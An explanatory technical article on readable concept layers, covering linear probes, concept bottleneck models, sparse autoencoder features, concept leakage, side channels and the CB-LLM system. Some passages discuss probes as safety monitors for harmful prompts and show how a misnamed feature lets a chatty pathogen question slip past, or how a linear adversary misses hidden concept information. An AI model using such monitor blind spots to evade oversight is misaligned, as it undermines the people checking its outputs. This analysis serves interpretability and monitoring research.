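# Readable Concept Layers in Language Models and Sparse Autoencoder Features as Classifier Inputs

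## How a decision is routed through named features, and what can go wrong

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Both compute their outputs using long lists of unnamed numbers. Someone who wants to know why a classifier flagged a message can read the message and see the verdict, but can't interpret the numbers in between.

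A model can route its decision through a concept layer, or concept bottleneck, whose units each have a human-readable name, such as "overpriced" or "mentions a dangerous pathogen". The next step, called the head, is usually a weighted sum that a person can check with a calculator. Some researchers choose the names in advance and train units to match them. Others use a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring patterns in the numbers inside a trained model, then attach descriptions to those patterns. Researchers hope the named layer shows what the decision is based on, but it can fail to do so even when every number in it is correct.

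### Activation vectors and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds an activation vector for every token, which is a list of numbers that summarises the token and its context. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small open models whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. There is little reason to expect any single entry to have one meaning.

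The information is there all the same, often in a form that a very simple classifier can pick up. A linear probe is such a classifier. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the score s into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe as a tool for studying what each layer does and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

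Probes now have practical uses too. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fits a probe to the activations just before a model writes its first token, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. Monitors that process the text itself add delay and require extra computation, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes as a promising alternative.

A probe's weights explain very little on their own, because nobody knows what each input entry stands for. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed, on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. Named inputs might reveal a fault like that, which unlabelled weights don't show.

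### Names first: the concept bottleneck

The modern form of the idea comes from work on images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with two parts. The first, g, maps an input x to k numbers, one for each concept, and the second, f, maps those numbers to a prediction. The output is f(g(x)), so the input affects the prediction only through the concepts. In the paper's x-ray task, f predicts a grade for knee arthritis from ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In its bird task, f predicts one of 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

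For text and a linear head the scheme becomes:

text → c = (c₁, …, c_k), then y = Wc + b

Here c_j is the activation of concept j, W holds one weight for each pair of concept and output class, and b is a constant for each class. (Koh and colleagues used a linear head only for the birds. Their arthritis head was a small three-layer network, whose weights do not read off so easily.)

Training needs examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures. Independent training fits the concept units and the head separately, giving the head the true concept values. Sequential training fits the concept units first, then trains the head on their predictions. Joint training fits both at once on a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. On the x-rays, the joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary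 network. On the birds, its species error rate was 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the independent and sequential models. Joint training lets the concept units shift a little to suit the task, which helps accuracy but is also a first reason to doubt that the units still represent the concepts they are named after.

The attraction of the design is that a user can correct the concepts it predicts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that one unit, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues say such a correction is meaningful only if the predicted concepts match the real ones, which they propose to check by measuring how accurately the units predict their concepts on new data.

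### Units first: the sparse autoencoder

A concept bottleneck needs someone to list the concepts beforehand, whereas sparse autoencoders start with the activations of a trained model. They rely on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than its activation vector has entries by giving each feature its own direction, and that this works because only a few features are present at a time. If this hypothesis is right, one can try to recover the directions.

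Cunningham and colleagues did so with a network that has a single hidden layer. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix M, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero, an operation that the field writes as ReLU:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions fᵢ, which are the rows of M, each multiplied by its activation cᵢ:

x̂ = Σ cᵢfᵢ

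Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term of the training loss grows as the rebuilt vector differs more from the original. The second term is the sum of all activations times a constant α, and it pushes most activations to zero. A feature is one direction together with its activation, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. If the dictionary is twice as large as the vector, a vector with 512 entries gives 1,024 features.

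Newer designs change the encoder and the way they enforce sparsity. Some keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the common objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity but contains no term for meaning.

The features have numbers but no names. To label them, Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts on which a feature was active and asked for a description. A language model then used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features of one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19 and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the second label had no predictive value.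 Lamsiyah and colleagues treat every feature description as a hypothesis and want it tested both on cases where the feature should be active and on cases where it should not.

Once the features have labels, they can serve as inputs to the same linear head, y = Wc + b, to form a feature classifier. In a concept bottleneck, each unit is trained to match its name and may fail to, whereas the names in a feature classifier are guesses about units that already exist. Some models combine the two approaches. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) describes an image classifier that extracts its concept units first, after which people label them by looking at the pictures that activate them most. This labeling does not scale to many concepts.

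### One decision with numbers

Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags prompts about biological weapons using three features and a bias of −1. Each feature contributes its weight times its activation to the score. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition of contribution for its explanations.

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
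|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a dangerous pathogen | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| asks about medical treatment | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| asks for step-by-step instructions | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The score is 2.4 + 0 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.6, and σ(1.6) is about 0.83. The classifier gives an 83% probability that the prompt belongs to the dangerous class.

The first feature does nearly all the work. Set it to zero and the score falls to −0.8, a probability of 0.31. Remove the request for instructions instead and the probability only slips to 0.80. The treatment feature is inactive and contributes nothing, but had its activation been 2.0 it would have taken off 1.6 and left the classifier at exactly 0.5. (Contributions add up in the score and not in the probability. The same 0.2 is worth about three percentage points here and about five near the middle of the scale.)

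Now suppose the first unit's name is wrong, and the unit actually responds to the prose style of laboratory protocols, whatever organism they concern. A home baker pastes in a carefully written protocol for growing yeast. The unit goes to 2.0, the score is 1.6, and the classifier flags the prompt with the explanation that a dangerous pathogen contributed 2.4 points. An auditor who sets the unit to zero will see the score drop by exactly 2.4, even though the explanation is false because the protocol involved no dangerous pathogen. The wrong name can also hide a real pathogen. A chatty question about anthrax leaves the unit at zero and gets through, and the record wrongly indicates that no pathogen came up.

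Four questions follow for any system that offers explanations of this kind:

1. Does the output depend on the named units?
2. Does each name describe its unit?
3. How much of the decision goes around the named units?
4. What remains unread in the network that computes them?

### Causal and semantic faithfulness

The yeast example passes one kind of test and fails another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 technical report from Guide Labs, names both kinds. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, who wrote it, have a stake in the matter because they built Steerling-8B, a language model pretrained with a concept layer. Their definitions set out what such a model should achieve. The distinction is useful whatever one thinks of the product.

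Causal faithfulness means that the stated contribution of a unit matches what happens to the output when someone changes that unit. Madsen and colleagues break it into three conditions. The unit must be part of the computation that produces the output, the predicted change in the output must match the actual change within some tolerance, and the test must use states that training has covered. A linear head meets the second condition exactly. The third is easier to overlook. Setting the pathogen unit to 50 would bring the sum to 59.2, but if no real text ever produces a 50, the result is little evidence about real decisions.

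Semantic faithfulness means that a unit's name correctly and fully describes what the unit encodes. Establishing it requires texts that should activate the unit if the name is right and texts that should not, since arithmetic on the head is not enough.

A feature classifier's decision depends on its features by construction, because it has no other inputs. The underlying language model's reply may not depend on those features. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the probed information, and Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count an interpretable component as built in only if it lies on the computation path, so that changing it directly alters the output. By that test,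 a feature can be on the path to the classifier's decision without being on the path to the model's reply.

### Names that are right but incomplete

A unit's name can also be correct but incomplete, when the unit encodes other information that the head uses. This is called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. The contribution reported for the unit is correct, but a reader still gets the wrong idea of what drove the output.

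*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to encode all of its concept but allows it to encode other information too. In the worst case, a unit could hold the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

The clearest demonstration of leakage is a handwritten-digit experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The researchers removed every four and five from the data, then trained two concept units, "is a four" and "is a five", and then a head that had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two units. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so the head should have scored 50%, the same as guessing. It scored 69%, even though the units had no exposure to the odd-or-even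 task during training. The units leaked information because they output a degree of confidence rather than a plain yes or no. Some digits are closer to the boundary of "five" than others, and these small differences carry enough information about the data for the head to beat chance. Rounding the outputs to yes or no doesn't fully solve the problem, since even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than the researchers expected.

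In a second experiment, the correct answer depended on three independent quantities, but the concept model had named units for only two. A network given the true yes-or-no values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The concept model reached 0.999 because its two named units also encoded the third quantity. Adding a spare, unnamed unit for the third quantity did not reliably remove that information from the named ones.

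Checking concept accuracy, the safeguard that Koh and colleagues proposed, does not catch this. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found image models whose concept units matched nothing meaningful in the picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that supports the answer "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the unit "young". It also notes that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect a model's performance.

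Researchers measure leakage with mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A unit leaks about the task if its activation carries more information about the final label than the true concept value does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where Ĉᵢ is the unit's activation, Cᵢ is the true concept value and Y is the label. It leaks about another concept if the same inequality holds with that concept in place of Y.

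### Paths around the layer

A side channel is any path by which information reaches the output without passing through named units. Koh and colleagues used the term for models that predict from the concepts and the raw input together. Gao and colleagues write the general case as y = f(c, z), where c holds the concepts and z is a vector with unnamed entries. Designers add side channels on purpose because a fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything a task needs.

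If a side channel adds 3.0 to the example classifier's score, the total rises from 1.6 to 4.6 and the probability to 0.99. The named features still contribute 2.6, and the explanation still lists them correctly. But without any of them the score would be 2.0, a probability of 0.88, and the decision would have been the same. Coverage is the share of a prediction that named units account for. Leaving out the bias, coverage here is 2.6 out of 5.6, or 46%. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel in the score even though each one matters, so a coverage figure means little without its formula.

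In a language model, the score for each possible next token can be a sum of concept contributions plus a residual. The sum always equals the score exactly, because the residual is whatever the concepts don't account for. Madsen and colleagues warn that the residual may account for most of the prediction, leaving the explanation correct but uninformative.

A concept model can have low leakage and still not use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two leakage measures for four types of concept model, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 for leakage about the task and 0.0124 for leakage between concepts. An ECBM scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, by far the lowest of the four, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

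Sparse autoencoders also leave an unnamed remainder, the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. A feature classifier drops this remainder, which can reduce accuracy but ensures that its decision depends only on the features. If researchers instead insert the autoencoder into a running language model and add the remainder back to preserve the model's behaviour, the remainder becomes a side channel that lets information reach the output without passing through the features.

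Not everyone wants to remove leakage and side channels. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that a strict bottleneck works well only if the concepts capture everything in the input relevant to the label, which real concept lists almost never do. Some leakage then restores accuracy, and the model can still respond properly when a user corrects a concept if its training includes cases where all the concepts are set by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that readers can no longer fully reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concept scores, but argues that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not.

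That last step seems too quick. A strict bottleneck with a poor list of concepts makes poor predictions, but they still follow from the values of the named concepts. Someone who wants accuracy and a way to correct mistakes can accept leakage, but anyone who wants to read off the reason for a decision has to know how much leakage there is.

### The network underneath

If the output depends on the units, their names are accurate, and nothing bypasses them, a reader knows how the classifier got from "mentions a dangerous pathogen: 2.0" to a flag. The reader still does not know why the unit's value was 2.0, because a large network with no named parts computed it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee covers specified questions about contributions, and they do not claim that a human can understand the entire model.

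Each feature of a simple sparse autoencoder is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries plus a constant, with negative values set to zero. Apart from that cutoff, it is a linear probe, and its weights are just as unlabelled. If a probe for harmful requests can fire on prompts that merely sound harmful, so can a feature named "harmful request". A human reviewer can use the name to decide what to check in the text, but still has to run the feature on many texts and look at the results to find out when it fires wrongly.

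## CB-LLM: adding a concept layer to a pretrained language model

Training a concept bottleneck requires concept labels, which are expensive to collect for text. Labelling 560,000 texts for 476 concepts takes about 267 million yes-or-no judgements. Two systems from 2023 used chatbots for some or all of this labelling. In Text Bottleneck Models (TBM), Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each text for every concept and fitted a linear head to the scores. GPT-4 also had to score every new text that the finished classifier sorted. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) introduced C3M ("ChatGPT-guided Concept augmentation with Concept-level Mixup"), which adds concepts that ChatGPT proposes and labels to a set that people have annotated. Neither approach is affordable on a large dataset.

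CB-LLM (concept bottleneck large language model), which Sun and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, adds a layer of named units to an existing language model and trains the result. This requires no human concept labels and only a few requests to ChatGPT. One version classifies text and another generates it. The classifier passes all information through the named units, but the generator also has a parallel layer of unnamed units, which makes its explanations much harder to assess.

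### Building the classifier

The concept names come from ChatGPT. For each class, Sun and colleagues give it four examples of features that often occur in that class and ask for more. For negative Yelp reviews, they include "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food" among the examples and ask for 100 others. Each class takes one request, so Yelp takes two and DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries about companies, plants, albums and so on, takes fourteen. The lists contain 208 concepts for SST2 (film reviews), 248 for Yelp, 216 for AGNews (news items on four topics) and 476 for DBpedia. Each concept belongs to the class whose list it came from.

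Next, each text needs a score for each concept. A sentence-embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of concept i in text x is the dot product of the two vectors:

Sᵢ(x) = E(cᵢ) · E(x)

This is fast because the embedding model processes each text once and each concept once, rather than every text-concept pair. Processing the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas labeling just 1,000 DBpedia texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

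Similarity is a crude stand-in for "this text contains this concept", so Sun and colleagues edit the scores in a step that they call automatic concept correction:

S′ᵢ(x) = Sᵢ(x) if Sᵢ(x) > 0 and concept i belongs to the true class of x; otherwise S′ᵢ(x) = 0

The researchers use the edited scores as training targets. They place the concept layer on top of RoBERTa, a pretrained model that produces a vector for each text, and train both until the units' activations resemble the targets. They then set negative activations to zero, because a negative activation for "overpriced" could mean either "not overpriced" or "cheap". Finally, they fit a linear head with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

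| Test accuracy | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.993 |
| Re-implementation of TBM and C3M | 0.927 | 0.953 | 0.897 | 0.984 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concept layer | 0.946 | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.992 |

With the correction, CB-LLM performs about as well as an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) independently ran CB-LLM once on AGNews and got the same accuracy to four decimal places. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the match is slightly less close, at 0.926 against 0.945 on AGNews.

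The correction accounts for most of this success, adding about 3.6 points on average. Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected model clearly beats their re-implementation of the earlier systems. Their figures support this with GPT-2, but with RoBERTa the uncorrected model is behind on three of the four datasets. The re-implementation used only 1,000 labeled texts per dataset, to keep the cost down. So embedding scores alone, on up to 560,000 texts, often did worse than a language model's labels on 1,000.

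### How the correction writes the label into the concepts

Take a negative review that reads: "The lobster tails were superb, but the bill was outrageous." The similarity scores below are invented.

| Concept | Listed for class | Similarity | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavors | positive | 0.42 | 0 |
| Generous portion sizes | positive | 0.18 | 0 |
| Overpriced | negative | 0.47 | 0.47 |
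| Rude staff | negative | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The review praises the food, and the embedding model detected that, but the correction removes the resulting score because the customer gave a low rating. Across thousands of reviews, training pushes the "amazing flavors" unit towards zero whenever a review is negative, whatever it says about the food. The target now means "praises the flavours and belongs to the positive class", not just "praises the flavours".

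"Rude staff" keeps its score of 0.11, although the review doesn't mention the staff, because the correction only removes errors in the scores of concepts that belong to the wrong class.

A reader could tell the class from the corrected targets by checking which list has non-zero entries, without knowing what any concept means. Suppose ChatGPT had returned two lists of random nouns, one for the positive class and one for the negative. The similarity scores would be meaningless, but after the correction only nouns listed under the true class could have non-zero scores. A head that added up the scores in each list and picked the larger total would correctly classify every review with a non-zero entry.

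This is concept leakage built into the training targets. For example, suppose that 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones praise the flavours, and that the classes are equally common. Knowing whether a review praises the flavours then gives 0.12 bits of information about its class, out of a possible 1 bit. Even with perfect embedding scores, the corrected target is non-zero in 60% of positive reviews and in no negative ones, so knowing whether it is non-zero gives 0.40 bits.

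Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) point out in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, the earlier workshop version, that the correction happens before training and uses nothing from the test set. The accuracy figures are therefore sound, but the explanations may mislead. Nobody supplies the class of a new review, so the network has to infer it from the text to match the targets, and it does this in the part that no one can read. An explanation such as "negative, because of unappetizing food" may then be backwards, with the food unit active partly because the review sounds negative.

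In C3M, a concept such as "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown, so the concept layer can accurately describe a negative review that praises the food. CB-LLM's concept names, by contrast, already include a positive or negative judgment, which the correction then enforces.

How far does this go in practice? Some of the published explanations look like the work of units that track sentiment more than content. For a review that praises a venue's food, sushi and helpful staff, the five largest contributions include "Engaging podcasts", "Responsive concierge service" and "Quick and easy setup". A complaint about the price of a haircut gets "Excessive fees", which fits, but also "No valet service". A one-line film review that regrets a lack of passion gets "Poorly executed voice-over narration" and "Excessive runtime". All of these point in the right direction and most of them describe nothing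 in the text. (Crude embedding scores could produce the same misfits without any help from the correction, so these examples can't separate the two causes.)

Ranjbar and colleagues also report concept-label purity, which reflects how closely units align with single classes. CB-LLM scored 0.820, while the four other models for which they report it scored between 0.385 and 0.510. The correction should produce high purity, but some of this alignment would arise anyway because ChatGPT wrote the lists class by class.

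However, the units still respond to content that the corrected targets train them to ignore, which suggests that the label has influenced the concepts without replacing them. In the negative lobster review that Sun and colleagues use as an example, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" are active, though the correction would have set both to zero had the review been in the training set. The unit "Clever and unexpected humor" responds strongly to a line complaining that a film finds "knees in the crotch" funny. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the label influences the units. Measuring this would take a few hundred mixed reviews in which people had marked what each one praises and criticises.

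### What the human ratings can detect

Sun and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a unit's name matched the five texts that activated it most. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the comparison system 2.75. CB-LLM's advantage was large on Yelp (4.33 against 2.67), AGNews and DBpedia, but the two systems tied at 3.47 on SST2.

The test was small, covering 20 of 1,148 units with 60 ratings in all. For each dataset, three workers judged each of the five concepts with the highest activations. The baseline is also unclear. The paper's main text gives it as the re-implementation of TBM and C3M, but the appendix describes a random baseline, in which workers saw randomly chosen texts next to the unit's name. A random baseline is much easier to beat than another concept model. The workshop version used a random baseline and reported that CB-LLM's ratings were 1.39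 times as high.

Even a large survey of this kind would miss the fault that the correction step can introduce. The texts that most strongly activate the "amazing flavors" unit will be glowing food reviews, whether or not the unit fails to activate on negative reviews that praise the food. Workers would need to see texts that praise the food but don't activate the unit.

Top examples can still show that a unit's name is too broad. The top five texts for the DBpedia unit "words related to ship, car, train" are all about ships, four of them warships. The unit may also respond to trains, though less strongly, but someone who read only the name would expect a more varied list.

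In a second task, workers compared two models' explanations for the same text. They preferred CB-LLM's in 50% of cases and the other model's in 28.6%, and called them equally good in 13.8%. (The published shares add up to 92.4%.) The workers judged whether an explanation seemed sensible, and a false explanation can seem sensible, especially when it has the right sentiment.

### Removing "overpriced"

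Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of removing individual units. People disagree about what counts as expensive, and prices vary between places, so a site might want its classifier to judge reviews on quality alone. When they removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews, including the lobster review, switched from negative to positive. That was about 7% of the test set. They then used a separate language model to check whether these reviews implied that something was overpriced, and it classified 2,162 of them (79%) as strongly implying this. Removing the "unappetizing food" unit flipped the classification of 370 reviews, of which 313 (85%) implied bad food.

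This is good evidence that the output depends on the unit. Some dependence is expected in a model with a linear head, but here a single unit out of 248 was decisive in thousands of reviews. Ranjbar and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on AGNews. Switching off the units that contributed most lowered the predicted probability by 0.309 more than switching off the same number at random. They add that such a test shows that the model relies on a unit, but not that the unit has a clean meaning.

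The 79% is also some evidence that the unit has something to do with prices. How strong that evidence is depends on the share of negative reviews that did not flip but that the checking model would also call overpriced. That share could be high, since customers who give one star often complain about the bill. If it were, say, 70%, then 79% among the flipped reviews would be weak evidence for the unit's name, whereas if it were 15%, the evidence would be strong.

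The experiment looks only at reviews that were negative to begin with, and the correction left the "overpriced" targets unchanged for those. The suspect cases are positive reviews that mention a high price, such as "expensive, but worth every penny", for which the correction set the target to zero. Showing that the removal turns negative verdicts into positive ones doesn't test these cases.

Removing the "overpriced" unit also doesn't make the classifier ignore prices. The haircut complaint activated "Excessive fees" too, and that unit stays in place. Other negative units may carry price information that isn't obvious from their names. If someone removes "overpriced" to make the classifier fairer, it may still penalise a business for being expensive.

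### Remedies for leakage, and longer lists of concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with first identifying leakage, in the 2021 work that included the experiment with missing fours and fives. There, the leak came from graded outputs, not from the labels. CB-LLM also has graded outputs, so it is open to both problems. It trains its concept layer before the head, so errors on the final task can't reshape the units, but this may not reduce leakage. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared joint and sequential training for diagnosing a severe lung condition and found nearly the same accuracy (0.69 and 0.68) and the same mutual-information score. The paper attributes the leakage to concepts missing from the list.

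Almudévar and colleagues, who trace leakage to the training objective, add a penalty for whatever a unit encodes beyond its concept. Besides the usual errors on the label and the concepts, their "minimal" concept bottleneck has a third term, which measures how far a unit's activation is from the value that one would predict for it from the concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept those values are fixed:

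target for unit j = +3 if the concept is present, −3 if it is absent

Under their assumptions, the penalty reduces to the squared distance between the activation and this target. It minimises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the activation Zⱼ still carries about the input X once the concept Cⱼ is known. In the digit example, it would pull the "is a five" unit to −3 for every other digit. The small differences in its activation between a seven and an eight, which had let the head beat chance, would shrink towards zero.

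The penalty also determines which activation to set when a user corrects a concept. If a radiologist tells an ordinary concept model that a bone spur is present, the model has no defined activation for "present". In practice, researchers use the 95th percentile of the unit's usual values, and the 5th for "absent". In the minimal model, the right values are known in advance. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models enforce a real bottleneck and beat existing alternatives on interpretability and response to corrections.

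This remedy would not fix CB-LLM, because the remedy assumes the concept labels are correct. If someone turned the corrected scores into yes-or-no labels and trained a minimal model on them, the penalty would pull "amazing flavors" to −3 in every negative review, whether or not the food was delicious. The penalty would therefore enforce the faulty definition more strictly than CB-LLM does.

The quality of machine-made labels is therefore a separate problem, and work on images suggests that it is a common one. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared an automatic labeling model's errors with random errors of the same kind, made by flipping labels. The labeling model's errors correlated with the underlying network's activations, while the random errors had almost no correlation with them. A concept unit could therefore learn the labeling model's errors along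 with the concept. CB-LLM's correction introduces errors that depend on the class, and the class is what the network detects best.

Researchers have also proposed tests for the damage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It then trains two simple classifiers on the weakest few concepts, one using the true values and the other using the units' activations, and repeats this with more and more concepts. If the activations of weakly related concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, they must contain extra information about the label. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead checks whether predictions get worse when a user replaces activations with the true concept values. If they do, the head was relying on information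 that the replacement removed. Both tests require true concept values for at least a sample of texts, and CB-LLM's main appeal is that nobody has to collect them.

Preventing leakage makes the choice of concepts more important, because a strict bottleneck loses whatever the list leaves out. Several successors for text work on this completeness problem. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues use a small language model to label concepts without human help, and add concepts one at a time, choosing those that are important for the prediction and that the model can reliably detect. In their February 2025 preprint, they say the method also addresses leakage. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* replaces the fixed list with concepts that a language model keeps suggesting, and a statistical procedure decides which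 to keep. The method did better than models without a concept layer on some text, image and tabular data.

The newest of these, *AnyBottle* (2026), connects the two families described in the previous section. It draws its concepts from an unsupervised pool, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and in each round adds the concept that best explains the current bottleneck's remaining errors. On six image datasets and two text datasets, its results were close to those of an unrestricted model, and it used fewer concepts than comparable methods. This search finds units that help prediction, but it provides no way to check whether their names are right.

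### Writing text: an unnamed layer beside the named one

A classifier can get by with 200 concepts. A model that writes text has to choose each next token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and for that it needs grammar, facts, names and the thread of the conversation. No list of concepts covers all this. Sun and colleagues therefore give the generating version of CB-LLM two layers next to each other, both fed by Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One layer has a unit for each concept and the other has units without names. A single linear step turns both into a score for each possible next token t:

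score(t) = Σⱼ Wₜⱼcⱼ + Σₘ Vₜₘuₘ + bₜ

Here the c's are the named activations, the u's are the unnamed ones, W and V hold the weights, and bₜ is a constant. The second sum is a side channel, so Gao and colleagues class CB-LLM as a hybrid design, which trades some of the match between explanation and computation for greater ability.

Without an added constraint, training may produce a model that doesn't use the named units. The unnamed layer can also encode a text's topic, so the "sports" unit can activate correctly during a sports story without affecting any of the words the model generates. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add an adversary, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the unnamed layer alone. As the classifier learns to identify the concept, they train the unnamed layer to make it assign every concept the same probability. If this works, information about the concept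 has to pass through the named units. The researchers discard the adversary after training.

The total loss has five terms:

L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + λR(W)

- L_c is the error of the named units in identifying the concept.
- L_t is the usual error of a language model in predicting the next token.
- L_e is low when the adversary's answers are close to uniform, and it acts on the unnamed layer.
- L_d is the adversary's own error in identifying the concept, and it acts on the adversary.
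- R(W) penalises large weights between the named units and the tokens, so that each unit connects to few of them, and λ sets its strength.

Sun and colleagues used the class labels of the same four datasets as concepts. The AGNews model, for example, has four named units, for world, sports, business and technology news. The concept units classify text about as well as a Llama 3 model fine-tuned for that purpose, with accuracies within one percentage point on every dataset. They also respond to context. In one review, the sentiment they detect is neutral at the word "zero" and becomes strongly positive at "zero complaints".

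To test how well the units control generation, the researchers set one unit to 100 and the rest to zero, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The steerability score is the share of texts that did.

| | SST2 | Yelp | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability with the adversary | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
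| Steerability without it | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity with the adversary | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity without it | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity of fine-tuned Llama 3 | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

The adversary makes a large difference. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, which is fair for SST2, where chance is 0.5. On DBpedia, which has fourteen classes, chance is about 0.07, so the score of 0.21 without the adversary means the named units had some influence, though not much.

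Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here the original Llama 3, predicts the generated text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text. CB-LLM's perplexity is twice that of ordinary fine-tuning on Yelp, 46% higher on AGNews, 37% higher on SST2, and slightly lower on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because broken text reaches values around 500. That is a reasonable argument that the model doesn't write gibberish, but the doubling on Yelp still looks like a drawback. When CB-LLM was built on Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), its perplexity was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning on all four datasets.

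### What a linear adversary leaves behind

The adversary can find only concept information that a weighted sum reveals. Suppose two unnamed activations, u₁ and u₂, are each either +1 or −1, with the same sign in sports stories and opposite signs in political ones, and that all four combinations are equally common. Together they determine the topic, but neither predicts it alone. A linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than predict "50% sports" every time. The adversarial loss rewards exactly this output, so by that measure the unnamed layer contains no topic information.

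It might seem that the final step couldn't use such a pattern either, since it is linear too. But it computes many scores at once, and the model turns them into probabilities together:

| Token | Score | Signs equal (+1, +1) | Signs opposite (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 3u₁ + 3u₂ | 6 | 0 |
| match | −3u₁ − 3u₂ | −6 | 0 |
| vote | 3u₁ − 3u₂ | 0 | 6 |
| senate | −3u₁ + 3u₂ | 0 | −6 |

If these four were the only tokens, the model would choose a sports word with over 99% probability when the signs are equal, and a political word with the same probability when they differ. The unnamed layer alone would determine the topic, and the adversary would not detect it.

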